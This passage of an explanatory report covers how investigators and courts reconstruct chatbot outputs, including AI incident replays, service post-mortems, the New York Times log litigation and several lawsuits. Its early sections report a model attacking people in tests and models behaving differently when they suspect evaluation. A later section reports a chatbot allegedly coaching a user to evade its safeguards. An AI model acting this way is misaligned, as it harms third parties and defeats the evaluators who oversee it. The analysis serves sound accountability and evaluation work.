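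These were not exact replays. The software's summaries called real people "personas" and described parts of the real environment as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones in every experiment. This was a sensible way to test whether Mythos 5 would attack without the misleading words, which it did. But as a result, the re-runs do not estimate how often the model would have attacked with the original summary.

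The wording of the direct question also affected the results. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. When the question was instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

### Whether a recognised test shows earlier behaviour

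AISI also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios on a simulated internet. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. Such figures can be too high if a model notices that the internet is fake and treats its actions as harmless, or too low if it suspects that someone is testing its conduct and behaves better than usual.

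Suppose suspicion affected the model's behaviour in a share *w* of the runs. If nothing is known about how it would otherwise have acted in those runs, the rate in the remaining ones lies between

(0.60 − *w*) / (1 − *w*) and 0.60 / (1 − *w*)

with limits of 0 and 100%. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, which gives a range of 59% to 61%. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified this purpose at least in part. With *w* = 45%, the range is 27% to 100%. The true value of *w* is probably somewhere between the two, because a model may not write down every suspicion, and it may also work out the purpose only when someone asks.

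For some models, the replay shows almost nothing about behaviour outside a test. GPT‑6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and with *w* = 89% the range is 0 to 100%. Newer Anthropic models behaved better than Mythos 5 but also suspected a test more often, so AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognising the situation.

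For the July incident, the model recognising a replay as a simulation is a smaller problem than it first appears, because Mythos 5 also called the real internet simulated at the time. A replay in which it makes the same statement may be quite close to the original, though the reason for the statement could differ. In the replay, the model might have noticed a mistake by the simulator, whereas there was no such mistake to notice in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That is good advice for deciding whether a model is safe to use, but a replay is weaker evidence of what caused a particular action in July.

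An ordinary chat avoids most of this difficulty. If a company still has the March configuration and sends it the complete input from the medicine conversation, the model receives the same text as before, and nothing in that text shows that this is a replay. The model could detect the replay if the investigator edits the input, invents search results or uses another model to play the user. The company could therefore be much more confident in a re-run of one disputed reply than in a re-run of the conversation that might have followed it.

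### Faults in public services

When a fault affects the public, companies usually publish a report on what went wrong, called a post-mortem, that doesn't include users' transcripts. A post-mortem, such as OpenAI's on the GPT‑4o rollback or xAI's on the Grok incidents, can establish that users encountered a fault between certain dates. An investigator also needs to know how many requests the fault affected to estimate the chance that a particular user encountered it.

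On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began producing meaningless text. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) shows that the service was back to normal about seven and a half hours after the company began investigating reports. OpenAI traced the fault to a change intended to improve the service. The software that runs the model calculated incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics processors, so the model picked slightly wrong numbers for its tokens.

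OpenAI did not publish the share of requests or users affected, so the chance that any given user saw this fault could be tiny or large. A user who remembers nonsense from that evening is still quite believable. If she instead remembers a fluent assurance that two medicines were safe together, this fault is a poor explanation, because it produced word sequences that made no sense. An ordinary wrong answer would fit her account better.

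Anthropic's September 2025 report on three infrastructure bugs is more useful here, because it gave the 16% figure for the routing error in the worst hour of 31 August. Someone who sent Claude Sonnet 4 one request in that hour had a 16% chance of meeting the error. If she sent ten and the system routed each one independently, her chance of meeting it at least once was

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 83%

If the system sent all of a user's requests to the same servers, the chance would still be 16%.

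The worst hour's rate of 16% also overstates the risk for a user who remembers only the day she asked. If the error affected 1% of requests in each of the other 23 hours, and she was equally likely to have asked at any time, the chance that it affected a single request of hers would be (16% + 23 × 1%) / 24, or about 1.6%.

Meeting a fault doesn't guarantee a bad answer. Suppose 2% of correctly routed requests and 10% of misrouted ones got a false reassurance. In the worst hour, the overall rate would be

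0.16 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.02 ≈ 3.3%

If a user read a false reassurance in that hour, the probability that her request was misrouted is 0.016 / 0.0328, or about 49%. A lawyer who argued that the routing error probably caused her answer would be overstating the case, even though the fault was published and affected 16% of requests. Anthropic could check its routing logs to find out whether the error affected her request, if it still had them and could identify her request.

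## Disputed chatbot outputs in court

A court can order a company to keep its logs and hand them over, so people who sue sometimes get evidence that outside investigators never see. The longest dispute over such logs is in the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other publishers, including the owners of the Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, have since joined it. One of their claims is that ChatGPT reproduced their articles for its users. To judge that claim, the court needs to know what ChatGPT showed a very large number of people over several years, while it was being updated frequently.

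### The copied articles in Exhibit J

The Times attached 100 examples to its complaint as Exhibit J. In each, GPT‑4 had received the opening of a Times article and continued it almost word for word, which the lawyers call regurgitation. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get such results. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI still accuses the Times of manipulating its prompts and says people do not use ChatGPT this way. In March 2026, OpenAI was asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

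Both sides could be right. Exhibit J is good evidence that GPT‑4 could reproduce articles, but it was never a sample of what users typed. The share of conversations that contain copied text is

rate = Σ *q*(*x*) × P(copy | *x*)

where *q*(*x*) is the share of conversations in which a user sends the input *x*, and the sum runs over all inputs. Prompting measures only P(copy | *x*). Suppose a certain prompt produces a copied passage half the time. If one conversation in 1,000 contains that prompt, it accounts for copied text in one conversation in 2,000. If one in ten million contains it, the figure is one in 20 million. Sending the prompt another thousand times would measure the 50% more exactly, but only logs of real conversations can show which of these figures is right.

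By September 2026 the two sides had done a great deal of prompting and had also searched the logs. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives these results, including its own description of the publishers' tests:

| Evidence | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | over 68,000 answers | no copying |
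| OpenAI's prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles | over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the articles' content on average |
| Publishers' prompts designed to force copying | over 250 million prompts | parts of under 2.6% of the works |
| OpenAI's search of real conversations | 20 million logs | 24 verbatim copies |

The 24 copies amount to 1.2 per million conversations. At that rate, the expected number of copies in OpenAI's 68,000 answers would be 0.08, so the test would probably find none. By the rule of three, finding none is also compatible with a rate 37 times higher. The logs are much stronger evidence for OpenAI's position than this test.

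The longest verbatim passages in OpenAI's brief are 29 and 43 words, far shorter than many in Exhibit J. But the experts' findings from the logs cover only what they searched for, and a search for exact wording would miss close summaries, which the publishers also complain about.

### The orders to keep and produce logs

OpenAI continued to delete some conversations after the Times sued. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that it still had tens of billions of conversations, so the few it had destroyed could not matter much. Three days later, Wang declined to reconsider the order (*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

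OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the parties, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI still had to retain most of what it had already set aside, except requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The order never covered anything deleted before May 2025, so it could not help with the first two and a half years of ChatGPT.

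Meanwhile the publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the publishers' works. Wang rejected the proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

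National Law Review reports that Wang considered even the seemingly irrelevant logs necessary for a complete analysis. The decision was statistically sensible because someone who receives only the matches from another party's search cannot check what the search missed or try a different definition of copying.

Removing personal details can also damage the evidence. OpenAI's first version of the sample contained over 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation, according to the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in the case. Wang called that version "unusable", and OpenAI supplied one with fewer redactions in January. If a tool hid only 5% of words at random, a copied passage of 29 words would remain whole with probability

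0.95²⁹ ≈ 23%

A search for exact matches would then miss most of the copying.

### Why the court wanted logs from before the filter

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, in two collections of 78 million and 10 million conversations. The logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

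Later questioning could not replace these logs. If the model generates copied text at a rate *g* and the filter blocks a share *b* of it, users see it at the rate

*g*(1 − *b*)

Before the filter was added, users saw copied text at the rate the model generated it, *g*. Suppose an expert sends a million prompts today and sees no copied text. By the rule of three, the visible rate is probably no higher than three per million. But if the filter blocks 99.9% of copied text, the model could still be generating it in as many as three answers out of 1,000. If the filter blocks all of it, the test provides no information about *g*.

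According to MediaPost, the publishers also allege that OpenAI added blocks aimed specifically at their works after they sued. Experts might get around some filters by testing through the API, but they would still need the old model. Even with it, they would not know what people had typed into ChatGPT in its first months.

Old logs may not be a fair sample. The publishers' sanctions motion quotes OpenAI as saying that the 78 million conversations were drawn from the same universe as the 20 million, and also that such collections are unrepresentative. Both statements can be true, because a company can pick an unusual set of chats from a complete archive. Anyone who wants to calculate a rate from the collection needs to know how OpenAI chose it.

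The experts for all sides identified 68 alleged cases of copying in the combined 108 million conversations, according to PPC Land. This total covers both periods, so it does not show how much effect the filter had.

### The motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and compressed tens of billions more into an unsearchable form. They also allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its logs for their articles, although it had already built tools to do so and had collected the 78 million conversations by June 2023.

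The News Plaintiffs also object to the sample of 20 million conversations. They say OpenAI deleted about 5% of the selected conversations despite the preservation order and replaced roughly another 5%, including 731,402 that it attributed to a processing error. They argue that this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web and might have drawn on their current articles.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing, and a spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In its August reply, OpenAI accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It also described the disputed conduct as routine in large lawsuits. In May, it had told the publishers that they had been able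 to inspect the 78 million conversations for over a year.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million sample and to treat as established that ChatGPT reproduced their work substantially and systematically. US federal rules on lost electronic evidence allow a judge who finds that the loss harmed the other side to order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge can presume that the lost material was unfavourable only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of it. The federal appeals court that covers New York requires only proof that this intent is more likely than not, which is the ordinary civil standard.

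Such a presumption would settle the issue for the trial without anyone learning what the deleted conversations contained. The motion was still pending on 4 September, when the publishers asked for judgment on ChatGPT-style outputs against Microsoft only. OpenAI's timeline of the case, which runs to 30 October, lists no ruling on sanctions, so the court has not yet decided how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles.

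### What the remaining sample can show

Because the sample contained only 24 cases, the rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.8 per million conversations. Wang put the number of retained consumer logs in the tens of billions, according to MediaPost. OpenAI's count would imply about 12,000 conversations with a verbatim copy in every ten billion, with a range of roughly 8,000 to 18,000.

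This interval covers only the randomness of sampling. If the missing conversations differed from the others, the sample could be wrong by much more. Let *r* be the rate in the remaining conversations, *d* the share of all conversations that are missing, and *k* the number of times more often that copying occurred in the missing ones. The true rate is

*r*[(1 − *d*) + *dk*]

The publishers have a plausible reason to think *k* is above 1, since people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may have been more likely to delete the chat. With *r* at 1.2 per million and invented values for the rest, the true rate per million would be:

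| Copying in missing conversations | 10% missing | 30% missing |
|---|---|---|
| As common as in the rest | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 times as common | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 100 times as common | 13 | 37 |

If 10% of conversations are missing, copying could have occurred in one conversation in 1,000 overall only if it was about 8,300 times as common in the missing conversations as in the surviving ones. That is hard to believe, so the deletions probably did not make a common event look very rare. But they could easily have hidden a tenfold difference, which matters to publishers who want to show how many of their articles reached users. The sample also cannot establish the rate before the filter if most of its conversations came later.

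Enlarging the sample to 120 million conversations would reduce the random error from about 40% of the estimate to about 16%, but it would not change the error from selective deletion.

Estimating *k* directly would be more useful. The preservation order should have preserved chats from mid-2025 that users had tried to delete, and experts could compare them with ordinary chats from the same months. Wang ordered a sampling exercise to investigate the deletions, but its results are blacked out in the public version of the sanctions motion. Using any estimate from 2025 would also require assuming that people's reasons for deleting chats had not changed since 2023.

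### What one person has to prove

Most people who sue over a chatbot's answer need to prove what happened in their own conversation. In an ordinary civil case in the United States or Canada, the claimant has to show that each necessary fact is more likely true than not. In the US, some claims require "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard with no agreed percentage. Criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

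In the medicine case, the investigator estimated the probability that the user had read a reassurance at between about 50% and 91%, depending on how often people misreport such answers. The upper figure would probably be enough for a civil claim, while the lower one would leave the case evenly balanced. But courts are reluctant to decide what happened to one person from statistics alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case, a woman said a bus had forced her car off the road, and only one company was licensed to run buses on that street. The court held that this was not enough to show that the bus was the company's. A similar problem would arise if a chatbot reassured 60% of users and the user in the case remembered nothing about her own answer.

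A user does not necessarily need a saved copy to prove in court what a chatbot told her. The US federal rules of evidence normally require the original of a document to prove its contents, but they allow testimony if the original is lost and she did not destroy it in bad faith. If she has a screenshot, the jury can consider it once she offers enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The company can then argue that it is fake or incomplete.

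She would also have to prove that the answer caused her harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that dangerous advice from ChatGPT led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. A complete transcript could prove what ChatGPT told him, but not whether he would have seen a doctor sooner without that advice. Medical records and testimony would probably be better evidence of that.

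### A screenshot and a varying answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a screenshot was enough to establish what the airline's website chatbot had said. Jake Moffatt had asked it about reduced fares after his grandmother died. In the screenshot, the chatbot said that a customer could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer included a link to a page stating this.

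Moffatt's case against Air Canada went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and applied the ordinary civil standard of proof. Nobody had to reproduce the answer, because an Air Canada representative had admitted in an email that the chatbot's words were misleading. The representative added that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. A later test might therefore have produced the correct policy and made an honest customer look mistaken. The tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

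In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the messages around the disputed answer changed its legal meaning, though the text of the answer was not in serious doubt. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. When he pasted in passages from the complaint, it summarised them accurately. When he gave it only a link, it first replied that it could not open the link. After he tried again, it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money.

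A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, given the chatbot's warnings and contradictory replies, and that Riehl himself had not believed it. As a public figure, Walters also needed clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI had known the statement was false or had recklessly disregarded the truth. The court found that he could not meet this standard or show even ordinary negligence. A genuine screenshot of the accusation alone would have omitted the warnings and contradictory replies that the court relied on.

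### Saved chats from a retired model

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that GPT‑4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a later suit in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

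A jury with the full conversations can read what ChatGPT wrote and judge whether the quotations are fair. Access to the retired model matters more for the claim that its design was defective. To test whether a stricter safeguard would have changed a particular reply, an expert would want to rerun the old system from that point in the conversation, with and without the safeguard. GPT‑4o is no longer available in ChatGPT, and its surviving API snapshots date from 2024, so the test would depend on whether OpenAI kept the spring 2025 version and the instructions it ran with.

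Separate lawsuits can rely on the same evidence. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. If those passages describe the same conversation, they provide only one example of what ChatGPT wrote.

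### The Tumbler Ridge logs

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. Van Rootselaar cannot testify about her conversations, so the logs are the main evidence of what ChatGPT told her.

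OpenAI asked the court to keep the logs secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026 because the company had not shown compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered their release on 8 December with narrow redactions, but held back conversations about weapons and explosives while the parties worked out how to seal them. OpenAI had also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, but Corley ruled that the company had not shown the law applied to ChatGPT.

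The order concerns access to the logs and does not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the shooting, but it allows the public to check claims that previously rested on leaks. In November, Mother Jones, whose publisher is also a plaintiff in the copyright case, reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. The report relied on several unnamed sources.

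On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and said ChatGPT had refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. At this stage a US court generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so neither side has to prove its version of the conversations yet.

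If the case continues, the number of refusals will mean little without the number of dangerous requests that ChatGPT answered. It could have refused 1,800 of 1,810 such requests, or 1,800 of 5,000. Even a single answer could matter if it gave her practical help. The full logs should let both sides count the requests it answered.

The two sides also disagree about whether updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI says they did not. The logs can show whether ChatGPT refused her less often after the updates, but a change in how she asked could also explain fewer refusals. To separate the two causes, experts would need to send the same recorded conversations many times to both the earlier and the updated versions.
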